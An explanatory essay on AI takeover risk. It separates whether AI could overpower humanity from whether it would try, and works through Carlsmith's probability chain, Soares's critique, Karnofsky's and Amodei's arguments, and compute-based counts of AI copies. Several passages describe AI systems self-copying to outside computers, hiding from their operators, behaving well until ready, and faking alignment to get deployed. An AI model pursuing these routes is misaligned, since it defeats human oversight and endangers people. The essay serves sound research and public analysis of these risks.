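# Whether AI Could Overpower Humanity and Whether It Would Try

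## What the ability premise and the motivation premise say

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world against human wishes and humans cannot regain it. The worry is about as old as the computer, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of it. Experts disagree widely about how likely a takeover is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the research, some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

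The case for worrying depends on two claims. The *ability premise* is that AI systems, alone or together, could succeed in a takeover if they tried. The *motivation premise* is that some AI systems able to take over would choose to try. People easily shift from one claim to the other, partly because a phrase like "dangerous AI" covers both.

Either premise can be true without the other. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system and steal from it. Suppose an auditor finds that she has the skill and the access. That is important to know about the payment system, but it doesn't show that she will steal, since most firms employ plenty of people who could steal from them and don't. Suppose instead that a colleague learns she is broke and resents her boss. That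 is a possible motive, but it doesn't show whether she could get past the controls.

Crossing the two premises gives four cases:

| | Would try | Would not try |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to succeed** | Takeover | No takeover, for as long as the motives of every able system hold |
| **Not able to succeed** | No takeover, for as long as the gap in ability holds; failed attempts may still do great harm | No takeover; one safeguard can fail without the other |

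Only the top-left cell describes a takeover. The two mixed cells are safe in the narrow sense that humans keep control, but each could become unsafe in a different way.

If AI is able to overpower humanity but unwilling to, safety depends on its motives. Carlsmith gives the case of a developer who knows that an AI could hack through the security measures and copy itself to outside computers, and who is counting on it not wanting to. The same must hold for every system with that ability, including later versions and systems built by less careful developers. Even if the AI behaves well, people could misuse it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that an AI that could dominate humanity and faithfully serves the people in charge of it gives those people the power to dominate everyone else. That would be a takeover by humans, which falls outside the definition above, though the outcome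 might be similar for most of humanity.

If AI is willing but unable to overpower humanity, it could become able without any change in its motives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the length of task AI systems can carry out on their own has doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. People are also giving these systems more resources. Even an AI that cannot win could do harm. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) considers one that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people without taking control of anything.

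### The vocabulary

Most of the argument concerns *AI agents*. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report that breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, defines an agent as a system that has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to reach them, and carries out those plans. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, is an agent by this definition. A thermostat is not, and neither is a chatbot that writes a business plan on request, unless it selects its output to promote an objective of its own. The definition doesn't require consciousness or feelings, only that a system behave enough like a planner for people to predict its behavior by treating it as one. Words like "try" and "choose" have this limited sense throughout the debate.

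An AI is *misaligned* if it has aims that lead it to act in ways its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still navigate the level well, but it had learned the wrong aim. Misalignment does not imply malice or any interest in power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats "will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question, since extra resources or continued operation could help a system finish a task with no hostile purpose.

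*Propensity* means how a system tends to behave when it has a choice, as distinct from what it can do. It is related to motivation but easier to observe, because a tester can count how often a model lies under given conditions without settling why. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in current models, describes loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and propensities to use them to take control.

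*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The ability premise does not require superintelligence. In Carlsmith's 2021 report, AI only has to outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.

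*Disempowerment* means that nearly all humans permanently lose the power to shape their future. Extinction would be one form, but humans could also survive and be disempowered. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three senses of the word. In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build decent lives for themselves, including the capacity to get food and shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes, which is the sense closest to the one used here. Bales also argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, so AI systems could become rich and influential without humans losing everything.

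Humanity could also be disempowered without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government until humans lose their influence, without any AI system having planned it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and distinguishes it from active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. The motivation premise matters only to active loss of control.

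### Three things that "motivated" can mean

Someone who says an AI would be motivated to take over might be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

The weakest claim about motivation is that the AI has a goal, meaning that it selects actions because they bring about some outcome. Carlsmith's 2025 essay points out that a goal gives an AI reason to seek power only if it reaches far enough into the future for the power to be worth getting. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computing power, but it would run out of time.

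A stronger claim is that power would help the AI achieve its goal and that the AI recognises this. The first part is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power, resources and survival are useful for a wide range of final goals. The second part depends on what the AI knows and considers. A Go program has a goal, and more computing power might well help it win, but it can't recognise this because it models only the board.

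The motivation premise requires that the AI would, all things considered, choose to act. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) emphasizes the difference between this and the previous claim, since an agent may not pursue power even if power would make its goals easier to reach. To choose a takeover, the agent must also accept the disempowerment of humanity as a consequence. For example, plenty of people would find a million dollars useful for nearly everything they care about, but most of them have never seriously considered committing fraud to get it.

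Carlsmith breaks that final choice into parts, and the employee is the worked example. If she steals the money she gets about $10 million and a life on the run; how much she wants that is her *ambition*. Getting it means lying and stealing, and her reluctance to do those things is her *inhibition*. Her *failure aversion* is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, with the police perhaps at the end of it. Against all this stands her *satisfaction* with the alternative, which is keeping her job. Carlsmith draws the comparison as a diagram, but it also works as a rough sum. With *p* as her chance of getting away with it, she tries if

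*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

The sum is crude, because she would have to do some of the lying even in a failed attempt, but invented numbers show how it works. Let ambition be 100, inhibition 30, failure aversion 200 and satisfaction 10. Carlsmith puts her chances at about even. The left side is then 35 − 100, or −65, which is less than her satisfaction of 10, so she doesn't try. She has goals and knows the money would serve them, so she is motivated in the first two senses but not in the third.

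### Two things that "able" can mean

"Able" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean that an attempt would have a real chance of success, or that an attempt would almost certainly succeed, and by many different routes. Carlsmith's example is robbing the local drug store. You might get away with it, but that is a much weaker claim than being able to rob it whenever you please.

If the employee's motives stay the same but her chance of success rises from 50% to 99%, the left side of the sum rises to about 67, well above 10, and she now steals. She is so unlikely to fail that the consequences of failure barely affect the calculation. Having many methods also makes theft more likely, because a thief who can choose among a hundred can probably find one she doesn't much mind. But she still won't steal if her inhibition is 95 instead of 30 and applies equally to every method, because the left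 side is then only about 3, even with a 99% chance of success.

The table's meaning also depends on which sense of "able" is used. If "able" means near-certain success, then any AI in the top-left cell takes over. If it means a real chance of success, then some AIs in that cell would try and fail.

Much of the older literature used the stronger sense. Bostrom calls it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Carlsmith, in the 2025 essay, reads the classic argument as assuming slightly more, that an AI could take over extremely easily and in a great many ways. Such an advantage depends on its setting. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world also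 takes more than the power to destroy, so Sotala defines a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society but not necessarily enough to control it.

Whether an AI could overpower humanity depends partly on where people deploy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the deployment environment as a third factor alongside capabilities and propensity, and breaks it into the importance of the systems the AI touches, its channels for affecting the world, and its permissions to act. An AI that runs cloud computing infrastructure has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the underlying model is the same. The ability premise is about whether an attempt would succeed in the world as it is, so these circumstances are part of it.

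The other complication comes from the words "alone or together". A group of AIs can carry out a coordinated takeover only if its members are able and willing to work with one another, so claims about what AI systems could do together often assume part of the motivation premise. For example, someone who says that a million copies of a model could overpower humanity usually assumes that the copies would want to work together. Carlsmith thinks copies of one model are more likely to cooperate than systems from different companies, but even the copies might not, since each might want power for itself.

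### The main positions

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, that AI's ability to defeat humanity would be reason to worry even before anyone had analysed its motives. Others, following Bostrom, hold that a sufficiently able AI would try to overpower humanity by default, because power helps with almost any goal. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of an opposing camp, which holds that the drive to dominate comes from natural selection and that AI, because humans design it, lacks that drive and has no motive to threaten anyone. Some people reject the ability premise and expect that AI will never be capable of overpowering humanity, or that human safeguards will always stop it. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), grants that sufficiently powerful AI would have a good chance of taking over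 the world if it chose to, but rejects both the view that it never would and the view that it inevitably would. Carlsmith connects the two premises by arguing that whether an AI has reason to try depends partly on its odds of success.

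## How Carlsmith's chain of premises divides ability from motivation

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a probability for each of its six premises, so a reader can work out how much of the worry rests on ability and how much on motivation. The conclusion is that an *existential catastrophe* will occur by 2070. Carlsmith uses that term loosely for an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. The table's labels come from David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In each row, the last column gives the product of the credences (subjective probabilities) up to and including that row.

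| Premise | Content | Bears on | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with the skills, planning and awareness to seek power | Ability, and some preconditions of motivation | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | People have strong incentives to build it | Neither | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks worth deploying | Motivation | 40% | 20.8% |
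| 4. Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | Motivation, and some ability | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | Mostly ability | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | Neither | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022, a year after releasing the report, he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%.

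### The premises one at a time

The **possibility** premise combines three properties. Superhuman skill at some set of powerful tasks is a matter of ability. The system must also be a planning agent and have what Carlsmith calls *strategic awareness*, a good enough picture of the world to see what power would do for it. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. An AI needs both planning and awareness to seek power as a means to an end, but neither is a motive.

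Carlsmith deliberately sets a low bar for ability here. He says he has yet to hear of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, so he errs towards including systems that might not be very threatening, even collectively. He therefore has to address ability again later, in the Disempowerment premise.

The **Incentives** premise is about the motives of people, not of AI. Carlsmith uses the word broadly. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make them uses flammable wood, he would say there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, developers might end up with AI systems that plan strategically because that was the most efficient way to make useful software. His main reason for doubt is that collections of specialised systems might do the work instead.

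**Alignment Difficulty** is the premise most plainly about motivation, though not purely. It concerns whether a system would seek power in the situations it would actually meet, which is a less demanding standard than having good motives in every possible situation. An AI that would misuse control of an electrical grid meets this standard if nobody ever gives it that control and it doesn't seek power in the situations it does meet. Developers can therefore make a system safe by limiting its abilities or circumstances as well as by changing its motives. Carlsmith's 40% reflects uncertainty about how hard this is. He thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that pretending to be aligned in order to get deployed is a fairly specific behaviour, which requires a particular pattern of incentives and has to go undetected by people looking for it.

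**Power-Seeking** moves from what systems would do to what some of them actually do. To meet the premise's damage threshold, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, the AI has to be fairly capable as well as willing. Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the premise also combine ability and motivation. Smaller incidents might already have led people to fix the problem, and the systems might have short time horizons or limited capabilities.

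The **disempowerment** premise is again about ability, now measured against everything people do in response. Skill at hacking, for example, matters only relative to the defences of the day. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign agreements, much as several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. The premise covers the combined effect of many failures, so no single AI has to win. Carlsmith settles on 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is far short of the loss of everything, but a world already in that much trouble may not recover.

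Even this premise depends partly on motivation. Thorstad points out that the desire for power comes in degrees, and that hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. A system could do enormous damage to gain some power without wanting anything close to all of it.

The sixth premise, catastrophe, is a judgment about value. Someone who expects AI to build a good future might accept the first five and reject this one. The premise barely affects the overall probability, and AI could take over even if it were false.

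### Why each credence depends on the ones before

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given* the first. Carlsmith extends this rule along the chain, so he assigns each credence assuming that all the earlier premises are true. His 40% for Disempowerment is the probability that AI will disempower humanity if people have deployed misaligned systems and those systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. He gives only a 13.5% chance that those conditions will be met, so his overall probability of disempowerment is much lower than 40%.

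Carlsmith's credence in a premise depends on which other premises he assumes. In an appendix, he gives a three-premise version of the argument that leaves out Incentives. His credence in Alignment Difficulty then drops from 40% to 35%, because a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying if nobody was keen to build such systems.

Thorstad drops the conditions and treats the six premises as separate claims. A philosopher looking for the weak point can then examine each claim alone, and the argument fails if any of them is false. But Carlsmith's credences don't apply to the premises when they are read this way. Multiplying unconditional probabilities gives the probability that all the claims are true only when the claims are independent. If two claims each have a 50% chance of being true, and are either both true or both false, the chance that both are true is 50%, but multiplying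 gives 25%.

The two premises about motivation are not independent. Thorstad observes that leading arguments for both rely on instrumental convergence. People defend Power-Seeking by saying that power is useful for many goals, and Alignment Difficulty by saying that it is hard to find a useful goal for which power wouldn't help. An objection to instrumental convergence therefore weakens the case for both. Carlsmith's conditional reading makes Power-Seeking harder to criticize, because a critic must assume that Alignment Difficulty is true and then explain why the resulting systems wouldn't cause much trouble.

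### How much ability and motivation each carry

One way to see what a premise contributes is to treat it as certain, leave the other credences alone and multiply again.

| Premises treated as certain | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Possibility | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 12.8% |
| Possibility and Disempowerment (ability) | 19.8% |
| Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking (motivation) | 19.8% |
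| All four | 76% |

The ability and motivation premises reduce Carlsmith's estimate equally, because each pair happens to contain one 65% and one 40%. A person who shares Carlsmith's other views but becomes sure that AI could win, or sure that it would try, should roughly quadruple the estimate, to no more than one in five. Assigning 95% instead of certainty to each premise in either pair gives about 18%.

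Possibility fits poorly in the ability pair, because much of Carlsmith's doubt about it concerns when such systems will arrive. He based his 65% on 2021 forecasts of how fast the technology would advance. A reader who expects them well before 2070 can raise that number to 1 without any view on whether the systems could overpower anyone. Disempowerment is the better test of the ability to take over, and setting it alone to 1 raises the total to about 13%.

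The recalculation also holds everything else fixed, so its 19.8% for certainty about ability is probably too low. One of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting Power-Seeking is that the systems might not be very capable, so anyone who becomes confident about ability should raise their credence in Power-Seeking too. Better odds of success might give an AI more reason to try, which would raise that credence further.

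Carlsmith puts little trust in the exact figures. His total ranges from about 0.1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and he reports that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Two other ways to divide the argument

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) set out what they call the "Ur-argument" for existential risk from AI. The first premise is that people can build AI that has goals and is smarter than humans. Such AI would be extremely effective at reaching its goals (capability). It would face natural pressures to seek power at human expense unless safeguards or friendly goals prevented this (power-seeking), and by default it would have neither (non-alignment). People would want to build it despite the risks (incentive), and once built, it would be extraordinarily hard to stop (superiority).

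Ability again appears in two premises, capability and superiority. The capability premise is much stronger than Carlsmith's Possibility, which requires superhuman skill only at some tasks. Superiority remains a separate claim because an AI could be good at reaching goals and still be unable to beat people who are trying to stop it.

Levinstein and Rushing focus on how capability and power-seeking interact. They argue that an AI with a distant goal will want *goal robust power*, a position from which it can still succeed when things go wrong. A traveller who carries taxi money in case the airport bus breaks down has more of this power than one who doesn't. The danger to humanity comes from *resource control power*, meaning command over things that humans need, and wanting the first kind of power doesn't always lead to wanting the second. Someone who wants a hundred thousand Twitter followers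 could get famous, get rich and pay people to follow, learn to write scathing tweets, or take over the world and make following compulsory. The best plan depends on their abilities and resources. Two AIs with the same goal but different abilities might therefore differ in whether they seek control over humans, which makes it hard to settle the motivation step before the ability step.

Levinstein and Rushing put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%. Carlsmith's probabilities for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, given the two premises before them, multiply to 26%. The events are different enough that the match is probably a coincidence, but on both estimates an AI motivated to seek power is a serious possibility and far from the default outcome.

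Thorstad also cites a related argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung uses five premises:

1. Humanity is able to build AI capable of disempowering it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, it will.
3. If people build such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some misaligned AI with this capability will try to disempower humanity.
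5. If such an AI tries, humanity will lose its power.

Dung uses "capable" in the strong sense that a capable AI would succeed if it tried. This makes the fifth premise nearly true by definition. It could be false only if an attempt began before 2100 and succeeded afterwards.

Dung's first premise therefore contains everything the argument claims about ability, and it is a far bigger claim than Carlsmith's Possibility. A reader who expects governments to shut down a dangerous AI in time would give Disempowerment a lower credence than Carlsmith does, but in Dung's version that reader has to deny that the AI was ever capable. Dung's version also has no counterpart to Carlsmith's trillion-dollar stage, where systems have done great harm and people can still recover. The strong definition does make the step from misalignment to an attempt easier to defend, because Dung can argue that an AI sure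 of success would expect to lose little by trying. Dung gives no credences and invites readers to supply their own.

### The objection to multiplying many steps

Carlsmith's model is *conjunctive*, meaning that catastrophe requires several conditions to all hold, whereas in a *disjunctive* model any one of several conditions is enough. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith as its example of the conjunctive approach and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as its example of the disjunctive one.

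In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) argues that the conjunctive format lowers the final estimate. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they assign each step a probability near 50%. With *n* steps, the product then tends towards 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. This mistake is usually called the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

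Soares assigns the six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He gives the ability pair a combined 81% and the motivation pair 86%, while Carlsmith gives each 26%. Each pair therefore accounts for roughly a threefold difference between their totals, and Soares's certainty about Incentives and Catastrophe accounts for the rest.

Carlsmith replies that some claims do need many things to go a certain way. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning during a shark attack deserves a tiny probability, and merging the steps into one would only hide why. He thinks the AI argument has at least three separate parts: advanced AI arrives in time, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. His three-premise version, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%. This agreement is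 weaker support than it looks because he wrote the three-premise version after getting used to the six-premise one and tried to keep his answers consistent.

Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of things going well, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares answers that this changes nothing, because the restated version lists good outcomes of which only one has to come true, so moderate uncertainty about each pushes the chance of survival towards 63 in 64. A fairer check would list what survival *requires*, and Soares gives an example with three requirements: twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Assigning them probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. These are not his own estimates, and Carlsmith objects that survival doesn't strictly need all three, since a mediocre research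 community might still solve an easy problem.

Carlsmith accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises are false, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound, but he would add only a percentage point or two to cover such cases.

Soares is more persuasive about correlation. If the early stages of a predicted disaster have already happened, they probably share a cause with the later stages, which should then be much more likely. Applying this to ability, he thinks few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to disempower humanity. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering a higher credence in Disempowerment for this reason. Doubling that credence to 80% would alone raise the total to 10.3%, although his May 2022 note doesn't say which premises' probabilities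 he changed.

Carlsmith, however, sees little connection between how easy alignment is and either how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds to it. Where the uncertainties are separate, multiplying the probabilities is correct, and a long chain should lower the estimate.

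## The view that AI able to defeat humanity is already reason to worry

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of ability and motivation, so doubt about either lowers his estimate. Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes leaves motivation out at first. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and asks who would win. He means literal defeat, in which the AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks anyone who expects the AI systems to win should already be worried.

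The essay does assume malice, as some readers complain, but it is only about how a fight would end. Its assumption that the AI systems would all work together matters more.

### Superhuman skill or sheer numbers

AI might defeat humanity through skills far beyond any human's, which Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". In Karnofsky's summary, such an AI could design better AI, break into software anywhere, manipulate people, get rich quickly and invent weapons that beat existing armies. It could also plan well enough to avoid trying anything that people might detect and stop. Skill at AI research matters most, because an AI with only that skill could use it to acquire the others.

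Some critics doubt that intelligence converts into power so readily. Karnofsky thinks the danger remains even if AI systems are only about as capable as people, because they could outnumber us. He compares them to a highly skilled population on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, that is trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even though the attackers could not come to Earth.

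### How many copies there would be

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will have access to enough machines to run it many times over. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need, and he chooses values that suit an arrival around 2036. He assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that one copy then needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second:

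10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies also wouldn't need sleep. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

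Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to match one working person has held up well. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token (a word or piece of a word) and needs 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Together, these estimates imply that matching one working person takes between 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> and 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Karnofsky's figure is near the top of that range, so he may have overestimated the computing power needed, at least for work that GPT-5 can do.

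His training figure is much further from present practice. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the training of a 2026 frontier model at about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, nearly 800 times fewer than he assumed. Dividing that by the computation he assumed for running each copy gives about 400,000 copies instead of 300 million.

The size of the training run matters because larger runs generally use more text. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay offers a rule of thumb that a developer who spends as much on running a model as on training it can generate about as much text as the model was trained on. If human-level AI arrived early, after a modest training run, there would therefore be fewer copies of it at first. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* makes this point, but adds that a modest run would occupy only a small share of the world's chips,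 leaving plenty of others to run more copies. Training runs are also growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, one would reach 10<sup>30</sup> operations around 2030.

Other estimates start from chips that already exist. Milkweed's *Compute as People* (2025) and 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) cover the whole world, while Epoch AI's estimate covers only OpenAI. The last row of the table uses Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 12 to 16 million Nvidia H100s, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At full speed those chips could run 240 to 320 million copies, but chips that serve users reach perhaps 5 to 30%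 of their rated speed.

| Estimate | Computing power counted | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | One future training run of 10<sup>30</sup> operations, reused for a year | About 300 million |
| Karnofsky's method with a 2026 training run | One run of 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, reused for a year | About 400,000 |
| Milkweed | The world's AI chips, end of 2024 | About 8 million |
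| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | About 7 million (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million) |
| 01.me | The world's AI chips, early 2026 | About 6.8 million |
| Karnofsky's running cost with Epoch AI's chip count | The world's AI chips, end of 2025 | 12 to 95 million |

On central estimates, people would still far outnumber AI workers. Even 95 million AI workers would equal only about 2% of the world's working-age population. The three estimates near 7 million agree less than they seem to, because one covers a single company and the other two cover the world. All three include only work that AI can already do.

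But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the world's capacity to run a given model grows about 3.4-fold a year, which would turn 6.8 million workers into about 270 million in three years. A few million could matter sooner if they all worked on improving AI, because Epoch AI counts only about 10,000 employees at the leading AI companies combined. Large numbers of human-level systems might then produce the superhuman skill that Bostrom had in mind.

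A more serious doubt is about how developers will reach human-level ability. Since 2024 they have improved models partly by running them for longer on each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that if a model needs a hundred times as much computing per task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers.

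*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) argues that Karnofsky's scenario is much less plausible if the first such systems cost as much to run as OpenAI's o3 did at its highest setting, about $3,000 per reasoning puzzle. The writer Gwern replied in a comment that developers can use an expensive model's solutions to train a cheaper one.

Later evidence supports Gwern's view. Anders Cairns Woodruff (2026) compared successive frontier models and found that their cost relative to human labour had not risen. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Expensive first models would probably delay the large AI population Karnofsky describes, but not prevent it.

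### Whether people could switch the copies off

Karnofsky concedes that AI systems running on servers are vulnerable, because people could shut the servers down once the danger became obvious. To avoid this, the AI systems would need somewhere to run that people couldn't or wouldn't switch off. They might get it with the help of human allies, or by hiding their activity from the companies that run them, and they would mostly behave well in the meantime. He offers these scenarios only to illustrate his main claim, that a large and capable population of AI systems would find some way. That claim is plausible but hard to test.

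Keeping human-level AI scarce would not remove the problem, because the world would then be full of computing power that a single escaped system could use to copy itself. Carl Shulman calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

### The objections Karnofsky answers

Karnofsky argues that AI systems without bodies could still recruit people, earn money and operate machines remotely. Amodei adds that people already do many things for others they have never met. AI could do damage in these ways, but holding power afterwards takes physical work. One commenter on LessWrong argues that AI systems that wrecked civilisation would soon lose the power stations they depend on. The commenter guesses that they would need many thousands of human-like robots, perhaps a million, to keep even a minimal economy going. Another commenter answers that the AI systems could live off existing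 chips and salvaged parts for decades. Both estimates are guesses. AI systems that left people in place to do the work would need fewer robots, but they would have to keep those people under control.

Karnofsky is weakest in answering the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, and their systems might hold each other in check. Karnofsky replies that only the systems' combined strength matters if they are willing to work together against humans, but their willingness is the point in dispute. A commenter on LessWrong expects companies to use AI to oversee their AI, and sees no clear reason why systems with different owners would trust one another. Overseers could also exploit the means AI systems use to build trust. If the systems plot by email, for example, a person can pose as one of them and ask about the plan. Karnofsky responded that the essay covers only what would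 happen if AI systems were aimed at defeating humanity.

Amodei gives a better answer, which is that many AI systems could go wrong in the same way at once, because AI companies use similar training methods and their systems may all derive from a handful of base models. Even then, the systems might not cooperate, since each might still seek power for itself.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could count on stopping a takeover in time. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. The analogy only partly supports his view. Defenders can mobilise quickly too, and, as one commenter on LessWrong observes, slave revolts have historically failed. Waiting is also risky for an AI, because developers will keep building rivals that might act first, so it may have to act before it is ready, while people can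 still detect the attempt in advance. Karnofsky has a stronger case for the narrower point that a quiet period proves little, since hostile systems that expected to lose would behave well.

### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky also wants to shift the burden of proof. Very few things could end human civilisation if they "tried", so he argues that before building one, people should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous rather than why it would be. Civilisation's long survival suggests that natural disasters big enough to end it are rare, but it gives no similar reason to think a new kind of agent is safe.

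This view is a reasonable rule for deciding what to build. If AI would certainly win, a 1% chance that it tries is a 1% chance of losing everything, and the builders should have some positive reason to think the chance is lower. But the view doesn't help much in estimating the risk. Making both ability premises certain raises Carlsmith's estimate from about 5% to about 20% if his other credences stay the same, and most of the gap between 20% and 100% depends on motivation.

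The thought experiment also makes groups that nobody fears look dangerous. About nine in ten people are right-handed. If they all worked together to overthrow the left-handed, they would win easily. Left-handed people don't worry about this because they know a lot about what right-handed people want and that such a conspiracy would never hold together. A group's ability to overpower others is alarming mainly when they lack that kind of knowledge about it. Karnofsky could accept this and reply that we lack it about AI.

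Nuclear-armed states are a harder case, because their ability is real and requires no improbable conspiracy. A government with a large arsenal could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, yet most people tolerate such governments, though not without worry. States negotiate arms-control treaties, watch one another's missiles and keep the means to retaliate, so they already treat ability as a reason for precautions. The comparison therefore doesn't refute Karnofsky's basic claim.

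People are reassured about these arsenals mostly because they know the incentives of the leaders who control them. Those leaders have to live in the same world as everyone else and would expect retaliation, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An AI able to defeat everyone combined would have less to fear from retaliation and no comparable record. But these differences concern the AI's motives and circumstances, so an argument from ability alone can't rely on them. Ability gives people a reason to worry about both nuclear states and AI, but to say which deserves more worry, Karnofsky has to return to the question he set aside.

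### Amodei's country of geniuses

Like Karnofsky, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats AI's abilities as reason to worry even when its intentions are unknown. In his January 2026 essay, he imagines a "country of geniuses" appearing around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all far more capable than any Nobel laureate and take ten actions for every one of ours. He asks the reader to assess the country as a national security adviser would. Its inhabitants might be completely obedient, or their motives might be strange and alien. Amodei doesn't settle which, but he expects a competent official to call the country "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

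Amodei's country has both superhuman skill and large numbers, so his case depends less on either one. Fifty million minds working at ten times human speed would do as much as 500 million at ordinary speed. That is more than any estimate in the table, and 6.8 million workers, growing 3.4 times a year, would not reach it until 2029. Cheaper models could bring the date forward, though Ord notes that AI which reaches this level by computing longer on each task might run slower than people. But even a country a tenth the size would be formidable if its inhabitants were as able as Amodei supposes.

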